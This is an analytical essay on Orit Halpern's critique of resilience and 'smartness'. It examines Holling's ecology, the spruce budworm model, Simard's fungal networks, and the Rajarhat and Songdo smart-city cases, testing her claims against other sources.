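# Orit Halpern's critique of resilience in computational systems

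## Halpern's claim that resilience has displaced prevention

Orit Halpern is a historian of science and computing who holds the chair of Digital Cultures at TU Dresden. Resilience is an ecologist's term for a system's capacity to persist by absorbing large disturbances and changing. Halpern argues that it has become a general goal of government, business and engineering, and that people who plan for it manage crises they might have prevented.

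Most of the argument appears in three texts. Halpern alone wrote *Hopeful Resilience*, an essay that the online journal e-flux published in April 2017. That year, Halpern, Robert Mitchell and Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan published the article *The Smartness Mandate: Notes toward a Critique* in the journal Grey Room. Halpern and Mitchell (2022) reworked the article as the introduction to their book *The Smartness Mandate*, which MIT Press copyrighted in 2022 but Halpern's later biographies date to 2023. Many sentences on resilience recur almost word for word in all three texts, so much of what readers know as Halpern's theory is joint work.

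The article and the book's introduction open with the same scene. On 6 November 2008, soon after the collapse of the American subprime mortgage market, IBM's chairman Sam Palmisano spoke to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York. He promised a "smarter planet", in which sensors and networks would gather the data for running supply chains, labor, energy and environmental protection. Halpern and colleagues see a political program in this sales talk. They write that others might answer a crisis with conscious planning and regulation, but advocates of smartness want to spread decisions among objects, networks and living things, and expect this arrangement to "take the place of deliberative planning". That phrase is the closest Halpern and colleagues come in these texts to claiming that resilience has displaced prevention, and it describes what the advocates predict.

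### Smartness and its four elements

Halpern and Mitchell use "smartness" to mean a way of knowing and governing in which networked sensors and algorithms continually adapt a system to its environment. In their book, they call artificial intelligence and machine learning the "bedrock" of smartness. The smartness mandate is the demand that every social process become smart in this sense. The 2017 article divides smartness into zones, populations, optimization and resilience, with resilience as the goal the other three serve.

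The idea of a population comes from evolutionary biology, where it means a large collection of individuals that differ slightly from one another. Some do better than others in their environment, and a form of memory lets successful differences recur. In a smart system, the individuals can be film preferences, bus journeys or fitness tracker readings as well as people. Netflix, for example, assembles its populations of preferences from users in 190 countries. An analyst can learn very little from a single trace, and patterns worth acting on appear only when an infrastructure connects millions of them.

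Such populations do not follow national borders, so Halpern and colleagues place smartness in zones, which are territories with exemptions from ordinary law, modeled on the free-trade zone. Zones still depend on governments to subsidize the cables and police the shipping routes. Developers also treat each zone as a prototype for the next version, a habit Halpern and colleagues call demo logic.

Optimization means finding the best available result under stated constraints, such as the fastest route or the portfolio with the lowest risk for a given return. Halpern and her co-authors borrow an example from the computer scientist Dan Simon. A salesperson who must visit 50 cities can choose among 49! routes, about 6.1 × 10⁶². A trillion computers, each checking a trillion routes a second for 15 billion years, would get through fewer than 10⁴² of them. Engineers therefore settle for good-enough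 answers and keep improving them. The example rules out only the method of checking every route. In 1954 George Dantzig and two colleagues used other means to find a provably shortest tour of 49 American cities. Halpern and her co-authors' broader point, that the best answer may change as the environment changes, does not depend on the example.

That point became more important between the article and the book. In 2022 Halpern and Mitchell renamed the element derivation, meaning drawing value from the difference between versions, prices or expected futures, as financial derivatives do. Under derivation, a failed optimization becomes something to learn from or hedge against. One of their examples comes from Louise Amoore's study of British border-security software. The program compares each traveler with a shifting norm that includes how they paid for the ticket and which meal they chose,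 and false alarms supply data for refining later alarms. On this account, responsibility for a false alarm diminishes with each revision.

### From permanent crisis to acceptable loss

In *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), the journalist Naomi Klein described free-market reformers who, from the 1970s on, used moments of crisis to shrink governments and deregulate economies. Halpern and Mitchell present the smartness mandate as the successor to that doctrine. The mandate's advocates treat crisis "as the normal human condition", so they no longer wait for a special moment to act. The argument about resilience begins with this assumption.

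They also assume that nobody can know what the next crisis will be, because the environment is always more complex than any system inside it. Planners who cannot name the danger try instead to build a system that keeps working through whatever comes. Halpern, following Bruce Braun and Stephanie Wakefield, who study the government of cities, describes the outcome as a state of "permanent management" without ideas of progress or improvement, in which the only promise is that the system will survive.

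Managers need constant information about a system to keep it running through unspecified shocks, so more sensing and more computing become the answer to every crisis. This is what most concerns Halpern and colleagues. The mortgage collapse of 2008 and the Tohoku earthquake of 2011 had nothing in common as events, but when both are classed as crises, smartness "always responds in essentially the same way", and the history behind each disaster is overlooked.

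A system can outlast the destruction of its parts. Halpern argues that planners who value only the survival of the whole will accept losses among its components, "be they individuals, ecosystems, or species". In a companion essay for Technosphere Magazine, she adds that resilience, combined with technology, makes sacrifice look like an economic necessity rather than the political choice it is.

The step from expecting shocks to giving up on prevention is weak, because a planner who believes that shocks are frequent and generally unpredictable can still prevent the ones that can be predicted. Only evidence from particular cases can show whether planners have stopped doing so. The step to acceptable loss is weaker still, since it depends partly on two meanings of "population". In an optimization program, a population is a set of candidate solutions, and discarding the poor ones hurts nobody.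 Halpern and colleagues move in consecutive sentences from data populations that managers can cull to a human species whose survival may require the sacrifice of "suboptimal" populations. The two may be connected in practice, but showing this requires evidence about particular people and what they lost.

Resilience in this argument also differs from robustness, a word engineers often use in its place. In a note to the Grey Room article, Halpern and colleagues, citing the media theorist Alexander Galloway, define robustness as a system's ability to keep its original configuration despite confusing input. A network that routes messages around a broken cable and otherwise runs as before is robust. Robustness is therefore close to what the ecologist C. S. Holling called stability, the tendency to return to equilibrium, whereas a resilient system may emerge from a shock with a different structure.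 Halpern and colleagues count robustness as one of many technical means of making systems resilient.

### Risk, uncertainty and the test bed

Halpern and colleagues explain why the unknown next crisis matters so much by using a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the American economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Risk covers dangers whose probabilities someone can calculate, as an insurer does for house fires using records of past fires, while uncertainty covers dangers whose probabilities nobody can calculate. Halpern and colleagues describe uncertainty rather loosely, as having no clearly defined endpoints or values. Halpern is more precise in *Hopeful Resilience*, where she quotes the social theorist Melinda Cooper on scenario planning and weather derivatives. Cooper is concerned with events whose probabilities can't be calculated from past frequencies, and with markets that trade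 on those events anyway.

The distinction matters for prevention. Suppose a flood would cause damage *D*, and a sea wall costing *C* would lower the flood's yearly probability from *p* to *q*. A planner who cares only about average cost will build the wall if *C*, spread over the wall's years of service, is less than (*p* − *q*) × *D*. Without *p* and *q*, the planner cannot make this comparison, and spending on a general capacity to absorb shocks becomes easier to defend than spending on a wall against one of them. Prevention can still be reasonable, since people take precautions against dangers they cannot quantify, especially when the worst case is very bad.

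Halpern and Mitchell contrast the present with the Cold War, when American strategists used tests and simulations to avoid a single catastrophe, nuclear war with the Soviet Union. They draw on the historian Paul Erickson and his colleagues, who describe the period's rationality as based on fixed rules and distrustful of innovation. Halpern and Mitchell argue that when uncertainty replaces a single foreseeable war, a test can no longer pass for a simulation of life. The test bed, they write, "makes human life itself an experiment for uncertain technological futures".

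The contrast is overstated, as the book's own chapter on resilience shows. Cold War scientists also experimented on living populations. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and in a 1957 memo the doctor responsible for the irradiated islanders suggested that they could provide valuable "ecological radiation data on human beings". The lack of an end point may be new. Strategists could say that deterrence had worked as long as no war came, but the managers of a test bed for unspecified crises have no comparable event by which to judge their success.

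### Flattening the curve

That chapter opens with the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2020 officials in many countries asked people to "flatten the curve" by keeping apart, so that infections would spread over a longer period and hospitals could cope. Halpern and Mitchell trace the chart behind the slogan to 2007 guidance on pandemic influenza from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

They find two assumptions in it. The first is that everybody will end up on the curve, and that the only choice left is how high it will be. Health officials had warned for decades that another disease would cross from animals to humans, but could not say which disease, when or where. They call pandemics "known unknowns", which fall somewhere between Knight's categories because the kind of event is certain but its particulars are not. The second assumption is that human-made obstacles will hamper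 any response, although people could in principle remove them.

The authors write that removing the causes of pandemics would require better urban planning, more social equity, stronger public health infrastructure, a transformation of agriculture and improved environmental management. They say public health professionals understand that these changes would probably prevent many pandemics. But in the authors' view, hardly anyone expects the changes to happen, however many lives they would save. So societies slow down social contact and wait out the virus, with the help of tracking apps, more digital surveillance and a move to online work and schooling.

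In *Resilient Natures*, an earlier version of the passage published in the journal Social Text in November 2020, Halpern wrote more cautiously that the same measures "might change the inevitability of future pandemics". The passage in the 2022 book replaces "might" with "would likely" but gives no evidence for the stronger wording. The observation that few people believed in the reforms is plausible as a description of a mood many readers in 2020 would have recognized, but the passage cites no survey, budget or government decision to support it.

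"Displaced" is therefore too strong a word for this case. It suggests that prevention lost priority, or at least that people lost confidence in it, but the authors themselves say that health professionals still understood what prevention would take. The 2007 guidance is also weak evidence of displacement. Its writers were planning for the weeks after a dangerous virus had begun to spread, when earlier prevention had already failed, so their silence about farming and housing does not mean that they had given up on either. One of the goals on their chart was to reduce the total number of cases, which makes flattening the curve partly a preventive measure.

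Some governments also tried to eliminate the virus rather than slow its spread. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020, adopted an elimination policy, and on 8 June reported no active cases. It gave up the policy only in October 2021, during an outbreak of the more contagious Delta variant. China kept to a much harsher version until December 2022. These policies count against the idea that officials could imagine nothing beyond managing the spread. They also weaken the link that Halpern and Mitchell draw between digital tracking and resignation, because both countries used phone apps to help stop transmission. But elimination began after the virus had emerged, and closing a border does nothing about the farms, cities and damaged habitats that Halpern and Mitchell list, so their complaint about those still stands.

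### Halpern's recent interviews and lectures

Halpern has since spoken about artificial intelligence in terms close to the book's account of smartness. In *Our computer systems mirror our economic ideas about markets*, a July 2023 interview with the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, she said that AI and neoliberal economics both rest on the idea of a self-organizing network. She said that AI becomes a way of coordinating the decisions of large groups without older liberal and democratic ideas of personhood, liberty and choice. She did not connect this with resilience in the interview. She rejected nostalgia and technophobia, and said that the future of AI "is not already known".

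In June 2025 Halpern gave *Planetary Design*, a keynote on generative AI, in Dresden and appeared on the New Models podcast in an episode about the habit of presenting AI as the natural path of human progress. She also directs Against Catastrophe, which the European university alliance EUTOPIA describes as a laboratory for envisioning "non-catastrophic futures".

In the abstract for her guest lecture *The Resilient Condition*, Halpern proposes to trace the idea of resilience through ecology, cybernetics and economics, and asks how models of nature as "constantly volatile and crisis ridden" now shape technology, habitat and life. The abstract does not mention AI. The lecture announcement lists *The Smartness Mandate* as her current book.

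## The budworm forest and the ecological origin of resilience

Halpern and Mitchell devote the fourth chapter of *The Smartness Mandate* to the history of resilience. Its central figure is Holling, but it begins a generation earlier, with the idea that nature balances itself. In the mid-1950s the brothers Howard and Eugene Odum studied coral reefs at Eniwetok Atoll, near American nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands. They believed such reefs lasted for millions of years almost unchanged, and asked how the reefs stayed stable. Howard Odum later drew ecosystems as circuit diagrams, in which energy flowed between populations and feedback corrected disturbances.

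*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report by Donella Meadows and colleagues for the Club of Rome, extended this kind of diagram to the whole world. Their computer model predicted collapse if population and industry kept growing, and they recommended a steady state instead. In Halpern and Mitchell's view, the Odums and the Club of Rome could understand change only as a return to balance or the beginning of a catastrophe.

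They present Holling as the ecologist who broke with this view. Their claim that he broke with these particular works is their own inference, since *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling 1973) cites neither Odum nor *The Limits to Growth*. Holling was criticizing mathematical models of predators and prey, which ecologists had analyzed mostly near equilibrium.

### Holling's two definitions

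Holling thought that ecologists were using the word "stability" for two different properties. He reserved it for a system's return to equilibrium, with a more stable system returning faster and fluctuating less. He used "resilience" for the amount of change a system can absorb while the relationships between its populations persist. He pictured the system as a point moving in a bowl with a slice cut out of one side. Stability depends on the slopes around the bottom, while resilience depends on the size of the bowl and how high the point must climb to escape through the gap.

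A system can be stable without being resilient. Lake Michigan's fishermen caught around six million pounds of lake trout a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches then rose for four years, but by the 1950s the trout had almost disappeared. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through a new canal, though lampreys were still scarce when the trout collapsed. Holling argued that decades of heavy fishing had left the trout unable to absorb even a small additional loss, while the steady catches hid the danger.

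Halpern and Mitchell misread the opening of Holling's 1973 paper, which contrasts an interest in whether species survive with an interest in how constant their numbers are. Halpern and Mitchell associate constancy with resilience and conclude that species may die out while the system carries on. Holling associated constancy with stability, and wrote that resilience directs attention to "questions of existence or not". One of his proposed measures of resilience was how far the forces acting on a system must change before at least one population goes extinct. So in 1973 he treated the loss of a species as a failure of resilience. This weakens the connection that Halpern and Mitchell draw between Holling and the acceptance of losses, although individual organisms do die in huge numbers in his best-known example.

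### Budworms and insecticide in New Brunswick

The spruce budworm is a moth whose larvae eat the needles of balsam fir and, to a lesser extent, spruce. Holling counted six outbreaks in eastern Canada since the early 1700s. In the decades between outbreaks, the insect is very rare and fir crowds out spruce and birch. When many firs are mature and several dry years come in a row, the budworm multiplies faster than its predators can eat it. The larvae kill most of the mature fir, then starve, and young fir grows back among the surviving spruce and birch. Holling called this forest highly unstable and argued that its instability made it so resilient. More recent research is consistent with part of this account. *Pairing Spruce Budworm Control and Minimal Understory Perturbations* reports that outbreaks come about every 30 years, kill between 33% and 99% of balsam fir, and can increase plant diversity.

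Halpern and Mitchell's account of insecticide use comes from a volume Holling edited in 1978, since the 1973 paper does not discuss it. Halpern and Mitchell write that New Brunswick began spraying in 1951 and that fewer trees died at first. Holling's group then studied records from 1951 to the early 1970s and modeled the forest on a computer. They concluded that spraying had enlarged the area in which an outbreak could start, because it kept alive the mature firs that budworms feed on. *Ordinary differential equations*, an online mathematics course, puts spending on insecticide at $95 million between 1952 and 1976, by which time conditions in the forests were again right for an outbreak.

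*A model of an Outbreak*, a teaching text, reports that the defoliated area grew from 10 million hectares in the 1910 outbreak to 25 million in 1940 and 55 million in 1970. The first of these increases came before the spraying. *Changes in Spatiotemporal Patterns of 20th Century Spruce Budworm Outbreaks*, a study of affected trees, found that the share of trees affected did not rise steadily, peaking at nearly 40% in 1914, 30% around 1950 and nearly 50% in 1977. Spraying may have affected the last outbreak, but these figures cannot separate its effect from that of other changes in the forest.

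### A model with two stable states

Halpern does not use the mathematical model that best explains how spraying could backfire. Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, described the forest with three equations, which *Spruce budworm infestations* summarizes as one each for larvae, branch area and foliage. If the forest is held fixed, the equation for larvae becomes, in scaled units,

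du/dt = Ru(1 − u/Q) − u²/(1 + u²)

Here *u* is the density of larvae, as a multiple of the density at which birds eat at half their maximum rate, and *t* is time, in units that depend on that maximum rate. *Q* is the largest density the foliage can support, on the same scale as *u*. *R* is the rate at which larvae multiply relative to the rate at which birds can eat them. It rises as the trees grow, because the birds must search more branches. The first term is the growth of the budworm population and the second is predation. Birds eat few larvae when larvae are scarce and many more as larvae become common, but the rate levels off once the birds are full.

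The population stays constant where growth equals predation. With *R* = 0.5 and *Q* = 10, this happens at three densities above zero: about 0.68, 2 and 7.32. Birds hold the population at the lowest density, and the food supply limits it at the highest, which is an outbreak. The middle density is a threshold. A population slightly below 2 falls to 0.68, and one slightly above it climbs to 7.32. At *R* = 0.6 the two lower densities no longer exist, and only an outbreak at about 7.93 remains. An aging forest can therefore enter an outbreak without any outside shock.

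Returning *R* to 0.5 does not end the outbreak. The population settles at 7.32 and collapses only when *R* falls below about 0.38. In an unsprayed forest, the larvae lower *R* that far by killing the firs. Spraying that saves the firs keeps *R* high, and at *R* = 0.6, any surviving larvae will multiply back to outbreak density once the spraying stops.

This explanation depends on birds controlling the budworm at low densities, and the evidence for that is disputed. According to *Avian Predation in a Declining Outbreak Population of the Spruce Budworm*, the ecologist Morris proposed such control, but Royama later found no sign in field data that small and large populations behave differently. Royama attributed the cycles to larval mortality that responds to population density after a delay. If he is right, the threshold in the equation has no counterpart in the forest. The model also omits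 parasites and disease.

Foresters have not abandoned prevention for resilience either, even in the forest that gave Holling his main example. Rhainds and Therrien (2025), in *Cost-Effective Monitoring of Spruce Budworm Larvae*, describe a long-standing practice of spraying microbial insecticide from aircraft to keep trees alive, guided by a threshold of 20 larvae per branch. Since 2014, researchers in Atlantic Canada have also tested early intervention, spraying small but growing populations before they become outbreaks.

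### Adaptive management and its route into business

Holling turned his view of ecosystems into a method called adaptive management. Scientists and managers meet in workshops and build a model they know is incomplete. They use it to compare policies under several scenarios, or possible futures, without having to assign probabilities to them. They prefer policies that leave other options open, watch what happens, and then revise the model or abandon it. *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design*, by Clark, Jones and Holling, used the budworm forest as the case study for a similar project, a science of ecological policy.

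Halpern and Mitchell see this method as an early form of smartness because managers constantly gather data in order to keep revising what they do. Holling was warier of data than this suggests. As they acknowledge, he complained in the 1978 volume that surveys of species and soils are expensive and seldom reveal what is about to change. Cañizares, Copeland and Doorn report in *Making Sense of Resilience* (2021) that he advised managers to concentrate on three to five critical variables. The demand for ever more sensors must therefore have come largely from other sources.

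The evidence that adaptive management carried resilience into business is also mixed. Halpern and Mitchell point out that Royal Dutch Shell set up scenario planning at about the same time, but they leave open whether Holling borrowed the term "scenario" from Cold War strategists. They describe a parallel but don't prove borrowing in either direction. Their main link between ecology and business is the idea that an ecosystem provides services, which lets a manager treat a forest much like a firm whose services must continue. They then connect this idea to business continuity management, which is corporate planning to keep chosen services running through any disruption. But Holling's 1973 definition of resilience concerns relationships between populations and does not mention services.

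The spread of resilience into infrastructure planning is better documented. Lindseth's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* quotes *Brittle Power*, in which Amory and Hunter Lovins called for a "design science of resilience" and credited Holling.

### Holling, Hayek and Friedman

Halpern and Mitchell compare Holling with two free-market economists. Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could gather the scattered knowledge that market prices combine, and he criticized *The Limits to Growth* in his Nobel lecture of December 1974. Milton Friedman wrote in 1971, as fixed exchange rates were breaking down, that traders needed a "resilient futures market" in currencies to protect themselves against later price changes. According to Halpern and Mitchell, all three men saw the future as uncertain and believed that flexible systems cope with it better than rigid ones.

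There is little evidence of influence. Holling's paper appeared a year before Hayek's lecture. Hayek had made his argument about knowledge as early as 1945, so Holling could have known it, but Walker and Cooper (2011) state in *Genealogies of resilience* that he never cited Hayek. Friedman's use of the word is even weaker evidence. As Halpern and Mitchell note, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paid for his article, and other economists had already called for resilience in currency reform. Friedman also wanted a market in which even large trades would barely move prices, which is closer to what Holling called stability.

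Holling and Hayek both doubted that experts could predict complex systems, but this resemblance is too general to make Holling's ecology neoliberal. Walker and Cooper also compare Holling with Hyman Minsky, a Keynesian economist who thought that long periods of financial calm encouraged reckless lending. Minsky wanted governments to regulate finance more closely. If Holling's argument resembles both Hayek's and Minsky's, it does not settle how much governments should intervene.

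Cañizares and colleagues read Holling in a way that is hard to reconcile with free-market economics. They present him as a critic of managers who pursue efficiency until they can no longer change course. He advised them to harvest less than the maximum, to involve local people in decisions and to stop subsidizing extraction, though only the advice on subsidies resembles Hayek's thinking.

The two readings conflict partly because they emphasize different decades. Cañizares and colleagues concentrate on Holling's early work and set aside his later revisions. Walker and Cooper see him moving closer to Hayek from the 1990s on. In those years he worked with leading economists and described forests, firms and institutions as passing through the same cycle of growth, conservation, collapse and renewal, with each system accumulating a kind of "capital" that determines its future options.

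The relationship is therefore best described as a merger, and it came late. Walker and Cooper cite a 2006 conference at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on what finance could learn from ecosystems, and a 2009 speech in which Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England compared the collapse of Lehman Brothers with the SARS epidemic. Even then the politics varied. They note that Hayek used complexity to argue against regulation, while Haldane used it to argue for regulatory reform. *Resilience as the policing of critique* adds that no particular group promoted resilience thinking, an objection to accounts that treat it as a tool of capitalism.

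Resilience scientists today also reject the idea that every system deserves to survive. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience is critical for navigating accelerating risk* describes fossil fuel economies as harmfully resilient and calls for transforming or dismantling such systems. It also warns that preparing for one kind of disruption can make a system more vulnerable to others, as research on rice farming in Nepal and Spain has shown. Halpern's objection still partly holds, because Cañizares and colleagues concede that resilience "seems to care little about distributive justice".

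### Optimization against adaptability

Halpern and Mitchell want to keep one lesson from ecology, that a system with no spare functions or populations cannot adapt. A perfectly optimized system would therefore collapse when its environment changed. They add that this lesson is hard to reconcile with the acceptance of loss, since nobody can know in advance which populations will be needed. They conclude that ecology can challenge forms of artificial intelligence built on the assumption that improvement always comes from fitting solutions more closely to a model.

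Holling supports the ecological half of this argument. He compared evolution to a game in which the only reward is to stay in it, and inferred that evolution favors flexibility over efficiency. For example, suppose one strategy has a 90% chance each year of tripling a population and a 10% chance of wiping it out, while another multiplies it by 1.5 every year. The first has the higher average growth factor, 2.7, but gives the population only a 35% chance of surviving ten years.

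The calculation also shows the limit of the argument, because an optimizer set to maximize the chance of survival would choose the second strategy. Optimization causes trouble here only because it has the wrong goal, and engineers can choose a better one. They can also optimize for the worst case or train a system under many different conditions. Halpern and Mitchell's point holds when the dangerous year is missing from the model, because then no choice of goal will take it into account.

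Their claim about AI is a single sentence without an example. It fits a program that engineers tune to fixed data and never update. It fits large language models less well, because engineers optimize them mainly to predict text, yet the models can do many tasks that nobody specified in advance. It also doesn't fit smartness as the rest of the book describes it, since smart systems use every failure to guide the next revision. Cañizares and colleagues raise the separate problem that infrastructure, unlike an ecosystem, cannot reorganize itself. Lessons from forests may therefore not transfer to engineered systems at all.

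### Suzanne Simard's forest networks

Halpern and Mitchell end their history with a forest they prefer to Holling's. Suzanne Simard, a forest ecologist at the University of British Columbia, studies mycorrhizal fungi, which live on tree roots and exchange soil nutrients for sugar. In a 1997 experiment, she and her colleagues gave paper birch and Douglas fir seedlings different carbon isotopes and found that carbon moved between the species in both directions. On net, the firs gained about 6% of the carbon isotope the seedlings took up through photosynthesis. Nearby cedars, which do not share these fungi, absorbed only a little, so the team inferred that most of the carbon had traveled through fungal threads.

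Later researchers mapped the fungi on the roots of Douglas firs in a plot 30 meters square, and found one tree that shared individual fungi with 47 others. Simard calls such highly connected old trees "mother trees", and argues that they support seedlings and help the forest recover. Halpern and Mitchell see this as a form of resilience that depends on diversity and on a forest's history. They also use her work as an example of sensors and data serving something other than the market, because Simard uses her maps to argue for sparing old trees and against clear-cutting.

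Their book appeared before the main challenge to this evidence. In February 2023, Justine Karst, Melanie Jones (one of Simard's co-authors in 1997) and Jason Hoeksema reviewed the field research in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. They concluded that too few forests had been mapped to show that the networks are widespread. They also found that results on whether seedlings benefit were inconsistent and could have other explanations, such as carbon moving through the soil, and that no published evidence showed mature trees favoring their own offspring through the networks. Unsupported claims about the networks, they found, had doubled in the scientific literature over 25 years. They judged the evidence too thin to guide forest management.

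Simard, Teresa Ryan and David Perry published a reply in 2025 that defended the research on fungal networks. The dispute also affects Halpern and Mitchell's claim that studies have shown trees warning one another of insects such as budworms. The best-known such experiment, which Simard co-authored in 2015, used potted seedlings in a greenhouse. Karst and her colleagues found no field evidence that mature trees send such signals to their offspring. Foresters have other reasons to keep old trees and mixed species, including seed, shade and healthy soil, so much of the practical advice still holds. But the image of a forest as a communication network, which made it so useful to a book about computing, depends on the disputed evidence.

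## Smart cities and flood designs treated as prototypes

In *Hopeful Resilience*, Halpern uses the term "resilient hope" for optimism and investment based on the expectation of catastrophe. She finds it in a new town outside Kolkata and in an exhibition of flood designs in New York. The *Grey Room* article and the book also cover the South Korean city of Songdo.

### Rajarhat New Town

Halpern did fieldwork in West Bengal in March 2016. Rajarhat New Town lies between Kolkata's airport and an older technology district. Planners intended it for technology companies and luxury apartments for their employees. By her account, the companies kept their main operations in Bangalore and other cities, and only secondary service firms came. Construction continued even though investors bought apartments that nobody lived in and some buildings had no connection to the data networks that were supposed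 to justify them.

Halpern writes that some 30,000 people lost their homes to the development, but she gives no source for the figure in the essay. In the book, Halpern and Mitchell repeat it as of 2016 and add that the total is now "surely much higher", without giving a newer one. Halpern writes that the displaced people came from lower castes and had never owned the land, so the state could take it by compulsory purchase and often pay them little. Many moved to shanty towns and looked for casual work, for example at the port, where she says dockers are worn out by their late thirties.

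The argument about acceptable loss needs evidence like this, but the evidence does not show that anyone removed these people for the sake of resilience. Work on the town began in the 1990s, long before India launched its smart-city program in 2015, and Halpern quotes no official who defended the displacement on grounds of resilience. She also mentions caste, weak land rights and property speculation, which are enough to explain the displacement.

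Halpern's most dramatic example is mistaken. She cites the collapse of a Kolkata overpass on 31 March 2016, which killed more than a dozen people, as an example of Rajarhat's disjointed development. She calls the overpass "recently built" and blames hasty construction with poor concrete, corruption and property speculation. According to *Bridge Collapse in Kolkata*, an account by India's National Disaster Response Force (NDRF), the overpass was still under construction and stood near Girish Park, in the old city. The first rescue teams had to travel there from their base in Rajarhat.

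The project was also slow. NPR's *Overpass collapse in Kolkata, India, kills more than a dozen people* (2016) describes years of delay past the original 2011 deadline, along with land disputes, workdays of four to six hours, and brick sewers unexpectedly found where two piers were supposed to go. Builders can still rush the last stage of a late project or use bad concrete, and corruption may have played a part. But the overpass was long delayed and ran through an old neighborhood, so it is poor evidence about the pace of speculation in a new suburb.

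### New Town's smart-city status

Halpern wrote in April 2017 that Rajarhat had never been designated a smart city. In 2022 she and Mitchell wrote that India's housing ministry had named New Town the "eighth most intelligent" of the country's 100 smart cities. The Ministry of Housing and Urban Affairs told parliament that it had selected New Town as a smart city in May 2016, so Halpern's 2017 statement was true when she visited but out of date by the time she published it.

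The confusion is understandable, because the state government soon changed its mind. In August 2016 a minister announced that West Bengal would leave the national program and build "green cities" instead, according to a Press Trust of India report listed in NDTV's *West Bengal Smart City*. Millennium Post's *State opts for green cities instead of Centre's smart city project* gives two reasons: the state would have to spend 5 billion rupees on each city, and the program required a water tax that the governing party opposed. The national housing minister later promised to review New Town's status amid reports that it had not carried out any projects, according to an article on Hardeep Singh Puri's website, *Centre to review smart city tag for New Town Kolkata*. But the state eventually took part. Government of West Bengal's *Smart City Mission* dates the company that runs the town's projects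 to August 2018.

Calling New Town "eighth most intelligent" overstates its result in a June 2021 ranking. Eastern Mirror's *Kohima among top 10 Indian cities in Data Maturity Assessment Framework* (2021) reported that it came eighth for "data maturity", a measure of how well a city government handles data. A city can score well on this measure even if its apartments are empty and its streets flood.

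New Town had about 100,000 residents on 30 square kilometers in 2022, according to New Town Kolkata Green Smart City Corporation's *Development and Maintenance of Public Green Space with Community Participation* (2022). That is roughly 3,300 people per square kilometer, compared with about 24,000 in Kolkata itself at the 2011 census. The low density is consistent with Halpern's account of empty housing, though offices, wide roads and unbuilt plots also contribute to it. In *India's 'Smart City' vision*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, Kar and Gebhardt (2026) credit the town with electric buses, solar power and better waste management. They also report that the area has lost around 60% of its green cover over three decades and suffers from flooding, pollution and uneven infrastructure.

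### Songdo and demo logic

Songdo is a district of Incheon that developers built on land reclaimed from the Yellow Sea. Sensors and cameras monitor its traffic and environment, and residents control heating, lighting and entertainment from screens in their apartments. Engineers there called the city an "experiment" and a "test" in interviews from *Test-Bed Urbanism*, a 2013 article by Halpern, Jesse LeCavalier and Nerea Calvillo. In their Grey Room article with Geoghegan, Halpern and Mitchell write that the engineers admitted that "the system did not work". In the book, they write that "many parts of the system" did not work. In both versions, the engineers expected to fix the problems in the next city, elsewhere in the world.

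The engineers' remarks illustrate demo logic. Developers open a district before all its systems work. When something fails, engineers record the failure and use it to improve the next version, which is often already planned. They then compare the new version only with earlier ones. Suppose apartments in one district use 200 kilowatt-hours per square meter a year, and those in the next use 180. The engineers can report a 10% improvement without asking who lived on the land before, or whether either district should have been built. By the time anyone could judge the first district as a whole, its developers regard it as obsolete. Developers can absorb protests in the same way, by treating them as one more thing for the next design to take into account.

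The residents of the first city meanwhile live with the faults, and people in another city get the repairs.

However, people can learn from a project's failures and still judge it. Aircraft manufacturers also use crashes to improve later designs, but regulators can ground a plane and courts can make its manufacturer pay. Such judgment depends on whether somebody outside the project has the power to stop it. Songdo's developers faced an outside limit when they wanted to offer medical tests in people's homes, because South Korean law restricted the transfer of health data outside hospitals. The network company Cisco, the steel and construction group POSCO and the local free-zone authority lobbied to change the law. This lobbying is stronger evidence for Halpern's concern than the engineers' choice of words, because it was an attempt to loosen an outside check.

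Songdo had about 200,000 residents by the mid-2020s, and they can judge it by its schools, trains and rents, whatever the engineers call it, so the interviews also do not show that nobody judges the city. The interviews are not evidence about India either. In *Hopeful Resilience*, Halpern attributes the same remarks to engineers of smart cities in general, right after returning to the subject of Rajarhat, but she cites no interviews with engineers there.

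India's data ranking of smart cities is a better example of demo logic than anything Halpern reports from Rajarhat. The ministry's method, set out in *Data Maturity Assessment Framework Cycle 2*, builds on lessons from an earlier round of scoring. Because it scores cities on their data practices, New Town could rise in the ranking while it was losing its trees.

### Derivation and the sold loan

A financial derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, or on an event such as a default. Halpern extends the idea to buildings, as this invented example shows. A bank lends a developer $100 million to build an apartment tower. When the tower is half built, the bank sells the loan to an investment fund for $102 million. The bank has made $2 million and will lose nothing if the apartments stay empty. The fund then buys a credit default swap, a derivative in which another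 firm agrees, for a regular fee, to cover the loss if the developer fails to repay. The developer goes bankrupt, and the fund recovers $40 million from the unfinished tower. The firm that sold the swap owes the fund the remaining $60 million.

Only the swap is strictly a derivative, but Halpern calls the whole pattern derivation because the bank profits from the difference between two prices for the same promise, not from anyone living in the tower. The loss moves to the firm that sold the swap. In 2008 the American government had to rescue the insurer AIG because the company had sold so much of this protection.

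This makes Halpern's comment on the mortgage collapse hard to accept. She writes that, by the logic of the derivative, there was no crisis and "in fact nothing changed". That might be true of a trader who had passed on every loss in time, but it was not true of AIG. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also changed American law by pushing many swaps into central clearing houses, which require both sides to put up collateral.

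Halpern's comparison between derivatives and prototypes combines a causal claim with an analogy. The causal claim concerns Rajarhat, where she says the rapid building came from heavy borrowing and investment banks had "likely" swapped the debt before construction started, though she acknowledges in a note that information about the financing is hard to find. Her account of the probable financing and the empty apartments comes from conversations with Ranabir Samaddar and Mithilesh Kumar of the Kolkata Research Group on 31 March and 1 April 2016. Both were well placed to know, and Samaddar had co-written a book about Rajarhat in 2013. But conversations about probable financing cannot establish which lenders sold which loans, or when. To show that selling the debt caused the overbuilding, Halpern would also need to compare these projects with others whose lenders kept their loans.

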